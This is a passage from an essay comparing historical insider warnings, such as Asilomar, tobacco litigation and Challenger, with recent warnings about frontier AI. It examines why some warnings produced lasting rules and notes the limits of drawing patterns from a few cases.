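| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes: two kinds of experiment | NIH, as funder | No | Yes | None | Guidelines still in force; committee and successor until 2025 |
| Reactor engineers, 1976 | No: end nuclear power | Regulators and voters | Few | No: three people | Only later, in 1979 and 2011 | None clearly theirs |
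| Parnas, 1985 | No: give up the shield | The Pentagon and Congress | No: a technical argument | Not on the panel; many outside | None | None |
| Tobacco, 1994–2009 | Yes: repay medical costs | Courts, then Congress | Thousands, then millions of pages | No | Smokers were already dying | Settlement since 1998; federal law since 2009 |

All three lasting changes followed a narrow request, but a narrow request was not enough by itself, since Franck's group also made one without success. Documents were decisive in the tobacco case because the companies had denied facts that their own papers proved. They hardly mattered in the DNA case because the biologists were not accusing anyone of hiding anything. Organised colleagues mattered in 1946 and 1974. In the tobacco case, state attorneys general and private lawyers did the organising instead of colleagues.

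Whether events confirm a warning is a poor predictor of its influence. The most durable rules on recombinant DNA came from a warning that no event confirmed, while Three Mile Island added little to the influence of the three engineers, who had left the industry three years earlier. An accident changes the rules for the people in charge at the time, and it may not help those who predicted it.

The decision maker's stake in the project comes closer to explaining the different outcomes than the power to act, which someone had in every case. In 1945 and 1985 the officials who received the warning were running the programme it criticised, and American nuclear regulators had inherited staff from an agency that promoted reactors. By contrast, Congress did not run the bomb project and Mississippi did not sell cigarettes. NIH did depend on the research it regulated, but the biologists asked for precautions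 that would let the research continue. Near and Miceli's theory of whistleblowing, in which organisations resist most when they depend on the criticised practice, fits all six cases better than any single column of the table.

### How the AI cases compare

The AI warnings that most resemble the lasting cases are the smallest. In 2024 the critics of OpenAI's exit agreements had documents and a narrow request that the company could easily grant. Colleagues publicly confirmed Coxon's account, and the summer's attack on Hugging Face had just made it vivid, but he had no documents and no specific request.

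The 2023 pause letter, like the 1974 letter from Berg and his colleagues, asked researchers to pause some of their work. Some of the 1974 signatories wanted to do the experiments they named, but most people who signed the 2023 letter were not training models more powerful than GPT-4, so they were asking others to stop. The biologists who did those experiments also mostly depended on a single funder. Frontier AI companies are funded by investors and sales, so no agency can stop their work by withholding a grant.

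The voluntary accord AI companies signed with President Trump in autumn 2026 also resembles the arrangement after Asilomar, with an industry accepting some oversight while Congress debates a statute. Revisionists about Asilomar would expect the accord to weaken the case for a law. But the accord has no penalty comparable to NIH's power to cut off funding to a laboratory that broke the guidelines. Biologists could also relax their rules after a few years because experiments with weakened bacteria showed that the danger was small. There is no agreed experiment that would show the same for a much more capable AI model.

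AI employees also lack a lasting organisation of their own. The atomic scientists' federation, which still exists as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*. More than a thousand people, about half the federation's membership, signed the AI employees' statement of July 2026, but signing it did not give them an office, a budget or a lobbyist. Several signatories were also the executives whose decisions the statement concerned, whereas the scientists on the two sides of the May-Johnson bill in 1945 were easier to tell apart.

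### The danger of a few chosen cases

Six cases can suggest a pattern but are far too few to confirm one. If a condition has nothing to do with success and has a 50% chance of being present in each case, it has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes. A historian who tries 30 such conditions has about a 38% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The decision maker's stake in the project is the kind of condition that people think of after seeing the outcomes, so its good fit here is weak evidence.

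A condition is more convincing if it also fits cases it was not drawn from, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their request was narrow, they had test data and memos, and they agreed among themselves. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, the customer, which wanted to launch, and the shuttle broke apart the next day. The warning failed even though four of the five conditions were present, as one would expect if the decision maker's stake matters most.

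Human gene editing tests the lesson of Asilomar. In 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other biologists urged scientists not to use new editing tools to alter the genes of future children. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. No single funder controlled everyone able to do the work. Scientists widely condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the twins were born.

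Both tests support the pattern, but they too are famous cases, and people remember Challenger because the shuttle broke apart. The same bias affects the statistics on whistleblowers. Here it probably leaves out cases where insiders had every advantage but failed to change the decision and no disaster followed, and cases where managers quietly took the advice, as Wiener's missile engineers might have done if his objections had persuaded them.

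A fairer sample would collect insider warnings first and then look up what happened. Since the years after Three Mile Island, for instance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a formal procedure for staff who disagree with a safety decision. Its files include some dissents that changed a rule, some that managers rejected and some that turned out to be wrong. No frontier AI company publishes a comparable record.
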